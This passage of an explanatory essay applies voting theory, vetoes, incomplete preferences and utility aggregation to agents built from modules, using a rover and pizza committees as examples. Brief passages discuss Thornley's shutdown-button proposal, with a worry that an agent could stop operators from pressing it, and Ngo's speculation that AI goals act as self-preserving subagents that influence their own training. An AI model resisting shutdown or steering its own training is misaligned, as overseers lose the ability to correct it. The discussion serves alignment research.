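Requiring every module's consent would also stop the rover's ordinary decisions from cycling. Caution would block the move from (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.6), and any other move from (1, 1) would make at least one module worse off. Giving each subsystem a veto is the strictest of the rules that require more than a simple majority for a change. Most of the less strict rules don't guarantee a stable outcome.

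### How many votes are enough

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved exactly how high the requirement must be. Suppose n subsystems choose among outcomes that vary in d dimensions, and a change needs q votes. A stable outcome exists for every possible set of preferences if and only if

q > n × d/(d + 1).

The proof assumes that the outcomes form a bounded region with no gaps or dents. It also assumes that preferences vary continuously and that no subsystem ranks a compromise between two outcomes below both of them. The table shows the smallest number of votes that meets the condition.

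| Dimensions | 3 subsystems | 10 subsystems | 100 subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 51 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 67 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 76 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 | 91 |

When n subsystems decide over at least n − 1 dimensions, only a unanimity rule guarantees a stable outcome. The threshold is nine dimensions for ten subsystems and two for the rover's three modules. A robot with a handful of modules and dozens of settings is far past it.

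When preferences depend on distance, the condition is sufficient because of a fact from geometry. Any n points in d dimensions have a central location such that a flat cut with this location on one side has at most n × d/(d + 1) of the points on the other. The ideal points of the subsystems that support a move all lie beyond a flat cut halfway along it. If the agent is already at the central location, no proposal can therefore attract more than n × d/(d + 1) supporters.

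*Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes an arrangement that shows why a lower threshold isn't enough. In two dimensions, it has one voter at each corner of a triangle. From any outcome inside the triangle, two of the three voters gain if the outcome moves towards the side that joins them. The rover's modules are arranged this way. With 100 subsystems, 34 could share one corner and 33 each of the others. Any two groups then have at least 66 votes, so no outcome is stable if 66 votes can make a change. If a change needs 67, the two smaller groups can't outvote the largest, and its corner is stable.

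For a list of T separate options, Greenberg's condition becomes q > n × (T − 1)/T. With twelve criteria and twelve options, q must be more than eleven, which means all twelve criteria. This is why winning on eleven wasn't enough to prevent a cycle.

A lower requirement may still work for a particular set of subsystems. If 30 of 35 must agree, Greenberg's result guarantees a stable outcome only in five or fewer dimensions, while Saari found that robust stable outcomes can exist in as many as 26. From six to 26 dimensions, whether one exists depends on where the subsystems' ideal points are. Schofield, Grofman and Feld worked out conditions under which a stable outcome survives small shifts in those points, which matters to an engineer who expects to retrain a module, because retraining may shift its ideal point. They found that common rules such as two-thirds and three-quarters have good stability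 properties when there are only a few dimensions.

### When 64 per cent is enough

Greenberg's condition has to cover the worst case. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, showed that a much lower requirement is enough if the voters' ideal points are spread out in a regular way. Under their conditions, no alternative can beat the average of those points when a change needs 64 per cent of the votes, however many dimensions there are.

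To see where a number like this comes from, suppose a very large number of subsystems have ideal points spread evenly over a triangle. The most uneven straight cut through the average point runs parallel to one side and divides the area into 4/9 and 5/9, so no proposal can win more than about 56 per cent of the votes against that point. For the equivalent shape in d dimensions, the larger share is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which rises with d but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent.

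Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions are more general than an even spread, but they still require something like a single hump over a region without gaps, so separate clusters violate them. The rover's three ideal points average about (1.67, 2). Any two modules have 67 per cent of the votes, so a 64 per cent rule would allow the same changes as majority rule. The theorem suits an agent with hundreds of similar subsystems better than one with a few specialised modules.

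Crès and Ünver asked why real institutions rarely require majorities above about 70 per cent, even though elections can involve dozens of issues. Part of their answer is that a few ideological dimensions tie the issues together. They took Greenberg's worst case, with one more voter than issues, and linked the issues at random to a few underlying dimensions. As the number of issues and voters grew, the arrangement of voters' positions almost surely became symmetrical, and the average position became stable under simple majority rule. This would rarely help with only three modules, unless a single underlying factor drove all the settings and Black's theorem applied.

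The voting procedure also affects how large a majority must be required. *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) considers a designer who must choose a voting rule before knowing the voters' preferences, which is roughly an engineer's position before training. The designer wants the smallest required majority that guarantees a stable outcome and makes every stable outcome efficient. If voters look ahead and can amend a proposal before the final vote, this majority is generally smaller than in a single vote. With three options, a simple majority is enough instead of two-thirds. If no voter is ever indifferent between two options, a simple majority is always enough. These results assume that voters look ahead, so they don't apply to short-sighted modules.

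### Stable wherever the agent happens to start

Requiring more modules to agree to a change creates a larger number of stable outcomes than needed. *Supermajority Politics* (Mahajan, Pongou and Tondji, 2021) counts the stable outcomes when the options lie along a single line. Suppose nine modules each prefer a different speed, and each may propose only the speed it prefers.

| Votes needed for a change | Stable speeds |
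|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 |

If changing the rover's speed takes five votes, only the median speed is stable. If it takes nine, the rover keeps whichever module's speed it started with. Similarly, Mahajan and colleagues say that two political systems with identical voters and rules can end up with different policies. An observer comparing two rovers with the same modules and rules but different starting speeds would infer that they had different goals.

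The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of government around this effect in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement a change requires. Adding a veto player either shrinks the set of changes that can pass or leaves it the same. How much it shrinks depends on how far the new player's preferences are from those of the others.

Suppose each module can veto any change to the rover's speed, and their ideal settings are 0, 1 and 4. Every setting from 0 to 4 is then stable. Adding a hundred modules with ideals between 0 and 4 would make no difference, because they would accept any change that the modules at 0 and 4 both accepted. But if the speed module's ideal rose from 4 to 40, every setting from 0 to 40 would become stable, whereas the same rise had no effect under majority rule.

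The same holds in two dimensions. If three modules each have a veto, every point in the triangle formed by their ideal points is stable. A fourth module with its ideal point at (2, 2), inside the triangle, would never block a change that the other three accepted.

If the rover starts outside the triangle, the modules will agree to move, but whoever makes the first proposal can choose where. From (−2.2, 0.4), all three would accept (0, 0), (1, 1) or (1.5, 1.5), and once the rover had moved to one of these, they would not all agree to switch to another. But with these vetoes, no series of votes can leave any module worse off than at the start or return the rover to a plan it has already left, and the outsider who sold the rover three swaps would have sold none.

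Vetoes protect whatever is already happening, whether or not it is safe. A caution module with a veto can keep a parked rover parked. But if a curiosity module also has a veto, it can block the caution module from stopping a rover that is already driving towards a cliff. To prevent this, a designer would need to exempt the decision to stop from vetoes.

### A committee that won't swap toppings

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth uses a committee whose members each have a veto to describe agents that lack a complete ranking of outcomes. His example committee owns a pizza and can swap it only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping.

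| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The committee prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has, because the pepperoni member blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the mushroom member blocks the reverse.

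The committee has a *preferential gap* between the two pizzas, which *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Similarly, the mushroom member would still block a swap for a pizza with extra pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility, and the pizza with extra pepperoni would then rank above mushroom.

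Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete*. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any incomplete preferences over a finite set of outcomes, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member has a utility function, and the committee prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first is better for at least one member and worse for none. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is two for the pizzas in the table, and would be three with three toppings and eight possible pizzas.

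This number may have little to do with how many parts an agent has. For example, fifty modules that always agree count as one member. Showing that some committee would make the same choices as the agent also doesn't prove that the agent contains a committee. Wentworth hypothesizes that people are made of negotiating subagents. One reader of the essay proposed a looser version, in which a decision needs consent only from the subagents that care about it and are strong enough to block it.

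The committee's choices also depend on its history. If someone offers to swap its plain cheese for pepperoni, it accepts and then refuses mushroom. If the mushroom offer comes first, it ends up with mushroom. An observer who saw only one of these sequences would probably infer a preference that the committee doesn't have.

Sometimes the history changes something that the observer can't see. Wentworth gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate outcomes removes the apparent contradiction. Similarly, each trader in a financial market accepts only trades that leave them no worse off, but past trades change how much wealth each trader has, and so change what the market as a whole will buy. If a rover's modules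 could trade battery allowances, two rovers with the same modules, in the same place, might make different choices because of trades that happened days earlier.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Vetoes protect the committee from a money pump, but it can still miss out on a better pizza. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza, and someone will offer to swap it for pepperoni and then, if the committee accepts, swap the pepperoni for a pizza with both toppings. A committee that considers only the next swap will refuse the pepperoni and never receive the second offer.

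Wentworth and David Lorell addressed this weakness in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), which largely reversed the earlier essay's conclusion. If vetoes make a committee miss gains, its members have a reason to sign a contract that limits their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell argued that such contracts, which may leave some choices to chance, will tend to make the committee's preferences complete.

Another pizza example shows how this could work. This time the members' scores measure how strongly they prefer each pizza, so they can compare gambles by their average score. A small pizza with both toppings is worth 2 to each member. A large pepperoni pizza is worth 5 to the pepperoni member and 1 to the mushroom member, and a large mushroom pizza is worth 1 to the pepperoni member and 5 to the mushroom member. The committee has the small pizza and will get an offer to swap it for a large one, which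 is equally likely to be pepperoni or mushroom.

| Plan | Pepperoni member expects | Mushroom member expects |
|---|---|---|
| refuse either offer | 2 | 2 |
| accept only large pepperoni | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| accept only large mushroom | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| accept either offer | 3 | 3 |

If the members wait for the offer before deciding whether to veto it, one of them will always refuse, so each gets 2. If they sign a contract beforehand to accept any offer, each gets 3 on average. If the committee could choose between the large pizzas itself, a contract to toss a coin would give each member the same average.

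The original committee had no preference between the small pizza and either of the large ones. After signing the contract, it will swap the small one for either large one. It behaves as if it added up the two scores, which come to 4 for the small pizza and 6 for each large one. More generally, if members can make contracts about any gamble, then every contract that leaves no further joint gain possible maximises some weighted sum of their scores. The weights depend on how the members bargain.

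### Can an agent keep its gaps without losing out?

The contract argument works well against a committee that looks only at the next swap and refuses any swap it doesn't prefer. Thornley replies that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to choose that way.

He considers a different trap, for an agent that picks arbitrarily when it has no preference. The agent can take a pepperoni pizza now, or turn it down and choose between a mushroom pizza and a pepperoni pizza with a slice missing. It has no preference between mushroom and either version of pepperoni, so it might turn down the whole pepperoni pizza and then pick the one with the missing slice. But its preferences don't force it to do this, and it can avoid the trap by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

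Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every trap of this kind without ever making it act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the policy now excludes B because B is worse than A. This would make the agent act against its preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A rather than face two worse options. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can work out what it would choose later.

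Gustafsson objected that once the whole pepperoni pizza has gone, the agent has no reason to care that it was available. None of the remaining options is better than the pizza with the missing slice. His own argument for complete preferences assumes that a rational agent considers only the options still open to it, the same assumption that led the forward-looking rover to pay for the road. Thornley's policy violates that assumption, and Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but a designer needs only a program that remembers what it has refused. Neither argument settles whether an agent would keep such a policy through further training.

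*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned this kind of reply into a set of theorems. An agent's preferences may force it into a sure loss, or they may merely allow it to accept a loss or pass up a sure gain. Petersen's rule prevents both. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and keeps applying that test to the plans it once had as it acts. The rule adapts one that Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. It requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. Petersen proved that an agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from the end never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen, even when chance affects the outcome.

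The rule would let the first committee accept pepperoni as a step toward getting both toppings. In the example with the large pizzas, it would exclude only the plan of refusing either offer, which gives both members less than accepting either. The committee avoids the loss that Wentworth and Lorell identified, but its preferences don't determine which of the other three plans it chooses.

### Has the agent completed its preferences anyway?

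Once the committee has picked one of the three plans, however, it will look as if it has a complete ranking. Accepting either offer fits an equal weighting of the two members' scores. Accepting only large pepperoni fits giving the pepperoni member more than three-quarters of the weight, and accepting only large mushroom fits giving the mushroom member that much. Someone who watched the committee carry out its plan could therefore describe its behavior with a utility function.

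A reader of Petersen's article objected that the rule doesn't stop an agent from completing its preferences, but just makes the agent complete them at the very beginning, when it picks a plan. Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't create a preference for it. If a mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards the hay, anyone can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have gone to the water.

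Petersen also considered agents that discover new choices. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew of, none of its gaps close. If they lead to new outcomes, some gaps may close, but never all. Suppose the outcomes fall into groups, such as kinds of food and kinds of drink, and the agent can rank outcomes within a group but not between groups. Then its choice will always remain arbitrary among at least one outcome from each group.

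The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. He wants an agent to have a preferential gap between outcomes in which people press its shutdown button and outcomes in which they don't, so that it has no reason to spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. The reader worried that an agent using Petersen's rule might start with a plan that settles whether the button is pressed, and then stop its operators from changing that. For this purpose, what the agent does after picking a plan seems more important than which plans it could have picked. Petersen's theorems show that incomplete preferences needn't make an agent worse off, but they don't by themselves show that an agent with such preferences will leave the button alone.

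Before the agent picks a plan, an observer who knows all its subsystems' preferences can narrow down which plan it will pick, but not to a single one. Afterwards, a weighted sum of those preferences may predict the agent's choices well until it faces options that the plan didn't cover.

### What can stop the members from making a contract

Wentworth and Lorell's argument also depends on whether the members can make binding contracts. If the offer turns out to be large pepperoni, the mushroom member gets 1 instead of 2 and would rather use its veto, so the contract works only if it takes that veto away. As with vote trading, a designer can prevent such contracts by making binding promises impossible.

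A contract may also not be worth the effort of working it out and enforcing it. In the example, each member gains one point on average. If that effort took more than one point from each member, they would do better to keep their vetoes and the small pizza. An agent that faces thousands of similar choices could cover them all with one contract, so this obstacle is more likely to prevent contracts for rare decisions than for routine ones.

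Private information is a harder obstacle to overcome. A member can exaggerate how much it would lose in order to seek better terms. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that bargaining between a buyer and a seller generally can't avoid this problem. When each knows only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if it must also be voluntary, give neither side a reason to lie, and need no outside subsidy. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best such procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so it misses about 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit both sides.

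The theorem concerns a single sale for money, so it doesn't carry over exactly to modules that trade influence. But modules have the same incentive to exaggerate whenever they report their own scores and benefit from the terms they obtain. A committee of such modules could keep blocking changes that all its members would accept if they knew one another's real preferences. An engineer who can read each module's scores directly could remove this obstacle and write the contract for them.

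## Does weighing strengths of preference remove the problem?

An engineer who can read each module's scores doesn't need to hold votes at all. The rover could add up the scores and choose the plan with the highest total. If module i gives outcome x the score uᵢ(x), and the engineer gives that module a fixed weight wᵢ, the rover maximises

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Each outcome gets a single number, so the rover's preferences can't cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to methods that ignore strength of preference.

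Suppose the modules score the three routes from 0 to 10, with the same rankings as before.

| Route | Caution | Curiosity | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 10 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| shore | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| ravine | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

With equal weights, the rover ranks the road first, the shore second and the ravine third. It would now refuse to swap the road for the ravine, because curiosity and speed would gain 8 points between them but caution would lose 10.

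The same method works when outcomes are points in a space. If each module's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from its ideal point, the total is lowest at the average of the ideal points, (1.67, 2), and rises with distance from there. The rover then behaves as if it had one ideal point, although that point is not the ideal of any of its modules.

A sum is more sensitive to extreme modules than a vote is. If the modules' ideal speeds are 0, 1 and 4, raising the last to 40 doesn't affect a majority vote, but the speed with the lowest total squared distance to the ideals rises from 1.67 to 13.67.

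### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the only possibility. He was writing about a society and its members, but the theorem applies equally to an agent and its subsystems. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

- The whole agent's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of Expected Utility Theory.
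- So do each subsystem's preferences.
- If every subsystem finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the agent. If at least one subsystem also strictly prefers it, so does the agent.

The axioms require preferences to be complete and transitive, and to meet a technical condition called continuity. They also require *independence*, which means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which is better. If all three premises hold, the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the subsystems' utilities, with a positive weight for each.

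*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Suppose an agent has two modules, caution and curiosity, and each scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Let U(a, s) be the agent's utility when caution gets a and curiosity gets s, with U(0, 0) = 0. The proof compares two coin tosses. The first gives (a, s) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, s) on tails.

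Caution has an even chance of a or 0 in both cases, and curiosity has an even chance of s or 0. Both modules are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the agent must be too. The expected utilities must be equal, which means that

U(a, s) = U(a, 0) + U(0, s).

When curiosity gets 0 for certain, the agent's ranking must match caution's. Caution is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and having a probability *a* of its best outcome, so *U*(*a*, 0) is *a* times some constant *w*. By the same reasoning, *U*(0, *s*) is *s* times some constant *v*. The agent's utility is therefore *wa* + *vs*. This version of the proof assumes that every combination of results is possible, but the general theorem holds without that assumption.

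The theorem shows what form the agent's utility must take if the agent is coherent and never goes against its parts when they are unanimous. It doesn't determine the weights. It also can't show that an agent made of parts will be coherent, because it assumes that the whole agent satisfies the axioms.

### Weights that depend on the options

Cycles return if the weights can change. A common way to make the modules' scores comparable is to rescale them so that each module gives 1 to the best option on offer and 0 to the worst. With only two options, each module gives 1 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other, so adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. The rover would choose the road if all three routes were on offer, but the ravine if only the ravine and the road were. An outsider could sell it the same three swaps as before.

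Weights can also depend on what the agent is doing. For example, the rover might double the weight of any module that scores 0 on the current route, so that no module stays at 0 for long.

| Current route | Module with double weight | Road | Shore | Ravine | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | curiosity | 17 | 26 | 20 | shore |
| shore | speed | 24 | 16 | 25 | ravine |
| ravine | caution | 27 | 22 | 15 | road |

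This isn't always a mistake. An animal that eats, then drinks, then eats again is responding to real changes in its needs, and if we include hunger and thirst in the description of each outcome, the cycle disappears. But if the rover is still choosing a plan and hasn't moved, only the weights have changed, and it could keep cycling through the same plans until its battery ran out.

### Where does the common scale come from?

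An engineer can multiply all the scores in a module's utility function by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the preferences between gambles that the function describes. But multiplying one module's scores can change which option has the highest total. If caution's scores were ten times as large, the rover would choose the road, with 107 points to the shore's 70. It would choose the shore if curiosity's scores were multiplied by ten instead, and the ravine if speed's were. In each case, the rover chooses the favourite option of the module whose scores were multiplied.

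Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that there is no real difference between a weighted and an unweighted sum, since the weights can be built into the scales. The choice of scales therefore determines how much each module matters.

The engineer could fix every module's scale by giving its best possible outcome 10 and its worst 0, whether or not those outcomes are on offer. This prevents the menu from changing the weights, but the scores now depend on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the rover discovers a glacier route that caution would score at −10 on its old scale, while the other modules' scales stay the same. After rescaling, caution scores the road 10, the shore 8 and the ravine 5. Their totals become 17, 18 and 20, which reverses the rover's ranking of these three routes even though it would never take the glacier route.

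For people, there is also a dispute about whether these utilities measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi against critics who say the utilities may not, arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. An engineer who only wants the rover to behave as intended can ignore this dispute and choose the scales by testing what the rover does.

### Adding up what modules have learned

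In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of these programs learn a *Q-value* for each action in each situation. The Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow, usually with later rewards counting for less. Modular versions give each module its own reward. The agent then adds the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

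Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, objected that this treats the modules as if they shared one goal. They used social choice theory to show that there is no ideal way to combine modules whose goals may conflict. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the properties that can't all hold once there are three or more actions. They include four of Arrow's conditions (unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship) and *scale invariance*, which means that rescaling any module's Q-values doesn't affect the choice.

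Scale invariance removes the advantage of using strengths of preference. If stretching or shifting one module's scale can't change the agent's choice, a preference of 1 point counts the same as a preference of 1,000. Only the rankings are left, so Arrow's impossibility result applies again. Adding Q-values avoids that result only by violating scale invariance.

Simpkins and Isbell tested how much this matters with a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid. One module learned to find food and another to avoid a wolf. At each step, the rabbit scored 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 otherwise. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module, the rabbit that added Q-values settled at a lower score.

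They compared it with a rabbit that had an arbitrator, a separate learner that chooses which module to follow in each situation. The arbitrator doesn't use the modules' Q-values, so changing their scale didn't affect its performance. It learned to follow the wolf module when the wolf was near and the food module otherwise.

However, someone has to write the arbitrator's own reward. In this experiment, it was the same score that the researchers used to judge the result. The engineer still had to decide how to weigh food against danger, but now did so in one place, the arbitrator's reward. An observer would mainly need to know that reward to predict such an agent's behavior.

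### When several learners do better than one

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) found in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that separate modules can do better than one learner trained on a single reward that settles the trade-offs. Their simulated agent had four internal levels to maintain, like an animal's food and water, and each fell steadily. The resources that restored them were concentrated in the four corners of a grid, so the agent couldn't stay in one place.

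One version had a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the agent's combined shortfall. The other added the Q-values of four networks, each rewarded for only one level. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total.

The single network needed a long initial period of random actions to learn well. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions provided exploration for the others. When the water module led the agent to water, the food module also received information about a new part of the grid.

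Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at a value the agent had never encountered. The single network then lost control of the other three and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. Their follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), found that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew.

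These experiments avoided the problem of scale because all four levels had the same target, starting point and rate of decline. The comparison also varied the reward formula as well as the number of learners. The modules' rewards depended on the square of each shortfall, while the single network's reward combined the shortfalls differently. The results are good evidence that an agent with divided goals can learn faster and adapt better, but the designers had made those goals easy to add up.

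### Work or play

Even with a common scale and fixed weights, an agent can fail to carry out its own plans if its parts discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay (a *discount factor* of 0.5). Work is worth 0.3 but loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay (a discount factor of 0.9). The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

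| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| play every day | 1.00 |
| work every day | 3.00 |
| play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same table and again put off work for a day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

The agent changes its mind because it weighs tomorrow's play and work differently today than it will tomorrow. Today, it counts tomorrow's play at 0.5 of its value and tomorrow's work at 0.9. Tomorrow, it will weigh them equally. In general, if the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the discount factors are γ₁ and γ₂, the agent ranks tomorrow's plans using the weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ today, and w₁ and w₂ tomorrow. The two rankings agree for all possible plans only if (w₁γ₁)/(w₂γ₂) = w₁/w₂, which requires γ₁ = γ₂.

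Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem. If the parts can have any discount factors, no agent can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, give every part some influence, and keep to its plans while its reward depends only on its current situation and action. To meet the other conditions, its reward must also depend on the past.

To keep to its plan, the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, a weight that it multiplies by the objective's discount factor after each day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working every day from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

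Changing the weights made the rover cycle between routes, but here keeping them fixed causes the trouble. Which one causes trouble depends on whether the agent's original plan already took the change into account.

Remembering the weights has a drawback too. After ten days, play would have less than 0.3 per cent of the weight of work, so the agent would follow its first-day preferences almost indefinitely. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights drift slowly back towards the agent's current preferences. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With a slow drift, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by its first-day preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, compared with 2.635 for an agent that ignores its earlier weights.

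The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv found a similar problem in groups of people. In "Collective Dynamic Choice: The Necessity of Time Inconsistency" (2015), they considered groups whose members share the same stream of benefits but discount the future at different rates. Any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship makes the group's choices inconsistent over time. They also showed that voting on such streams leads to intransitive choices.

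Averaging makes a group seem especially impatient about the present. If two members have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the group values a benefit tomorrow at 70 per cent of the same benefit today, but a benefit in eleven days at 90 per cent of the same benefit in ten days. In experiments that Jackson and Yariv published in 2014, about three-quarters of the people who chose on behalf of others showed this pattern. An observer who saw it in a single agent might attribute it to weak self-control, even though each of the agent's parts was consistent.

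### Parts that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parts assign the same probabilities to events. In 2017, the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what an efficient agreement looks like when the parts' probabilities differ. He later developed the idea with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell under the name *negotiable reinforcement learning*.

Suppose the speed module thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the ravine is clear, and caution thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Before finding out, they must agree how to share control of the rover for the rest of the day. An efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum of what each module expects by its own probabilities. For each possible observation o, the sum contains the terms

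w₁P₁(o)u₁ + w₂P₂(o)u₂.

Each module's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, so modules that predict better gain influence relative to the others. If the modules start with equal weights and the ravine turns out to be clear, the speed module will have four times the caution module's weight. If the ravine is blocked, the caution module will have four times the speed module's weight.

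Both modules would accept this bet. Suppose a share c of the day's control is worth √c to each of them. Splitting control equally gives each 0.71. Under the bet, the winner gets 16/17 of the control, and each module expects an average of 0.82 because it thinks it will probably win. But if the ravine is actually as likely to be clear as blocked, each will get only 0.61 on average. Pitis makes the more general point that when the agent combining the preferences has better information than its parts, letting them bet on their own beliefs can leave them worse off.

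The bets could also reduce caution's influence before it is most needed. If caution puts the daily chance of a rockslide at 1 per cent and speed puts it at zero, a hundred days without one will reduce caution's weight to about 37 per cent of speed's, even if caution's estimate is exactly right. A rockslide would then reduce speed's weight to zero, but that might be too late to save the rover.

### Coalitions that don't merge

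All these methods treat the agent's parts as inputs to a formula. Richard Ngo, in *Coalitional agency*, proposes treating them as members of a coalition who go on defending their interests. Ngo, an AI researcher, makes three assumptions:

- An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others over how they change.
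- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

On this view, a simple subagent could keep its influence long after others had become much more capable, because of an earlier agreement. Ngo calls the proposal speculative and raises objections to each assumption. It isn't clear that parts of an AI system could understand their situation. Training might also change the system's goals without any bargaining, although Ngo thinks advanced systems could influence their own training, for example by choosing the data.

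Ngo's case against simply adding up utilities begins with an example in which Alice and Bob divide a cake. Each values cake in exact proportion to how much they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the agent gives all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If their weights are equal, every division is equally good, and a tiny bribe could decide it. They might prefer to toss a coin, but an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also want to back out.

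The example depends on a second slice being worth as much as the first. If a share c of the cake is worth √c, equal weights lead to an equal split, and giving Alice twice Bob's weight gives her 80 per cent. Readers replied that even with the original assumption, Alice and Bob could agree to give the cake to whoever turned out to be cheaper to supply. Both would prefer this to half a cake for certain, because each would have an even chance of getting more than twice as much.

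Another reader objected more generally, applying Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts to mergers. If two agents can merge in any way they like, including by letting chance decide between mergers, both could do better than in any coalition that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

Ngo replied that the argument leaves out who would hold power after the merger. A married couple who divide up responsibilities will sometimes make choices that don't fit together. In theory, they could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while giving the other's interests their proper weight. But the other spouse would have no way to make sure this continued, and would sensibly refuse. Ngo thinks coalitions accept some waste for the same reason, and suggests they use procedures that each member has an incentive to follow, such as having one person cut the cake and the other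 choose.

Another reply was that the two agents could build a new agent together, each checking the construction, and then give it their resources. Ngo accepts that this could work if the new agent's code contained an explicit utility function. It wouldn't help if the agents were neural networks that neither could interpret. An agent might also gain by exaggerating its preferences, or by changing itself to make the exaggeration true before the other agent checked.

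Ngo's own proposal has a similar difficulty, because a coalition also needs its members to keep their agreements. A later version of an agent may have to give up a lot to keep a promise made by an earlier, less capable version, and there may be no outsider who can enforce it. Ngo suggests that agents might keep such promises because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ngo leaves open whether this would be enough.

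The efficiency objection is mathematically correct, and it applies directly to a rover whose engineer can read every module's scores and impose a sum. Ngo's reply matters more for agents whose parts develop through training and can't verify one another's preferences. Such an agent might divide control between its parts, as the rover did when speed and caution each controlled one setting, and it might likewise settle on an outcome that all its parts rank below the same alternative. An observer who tried to explain that choice as maximising a weighted sum would find no weights that fit.

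## Do the circuits of a neural network combine like voters?

The parts of a large language model develop through training, and no engineer assigns them votes or voting weights. Their outputs still combine, mostly by addition.

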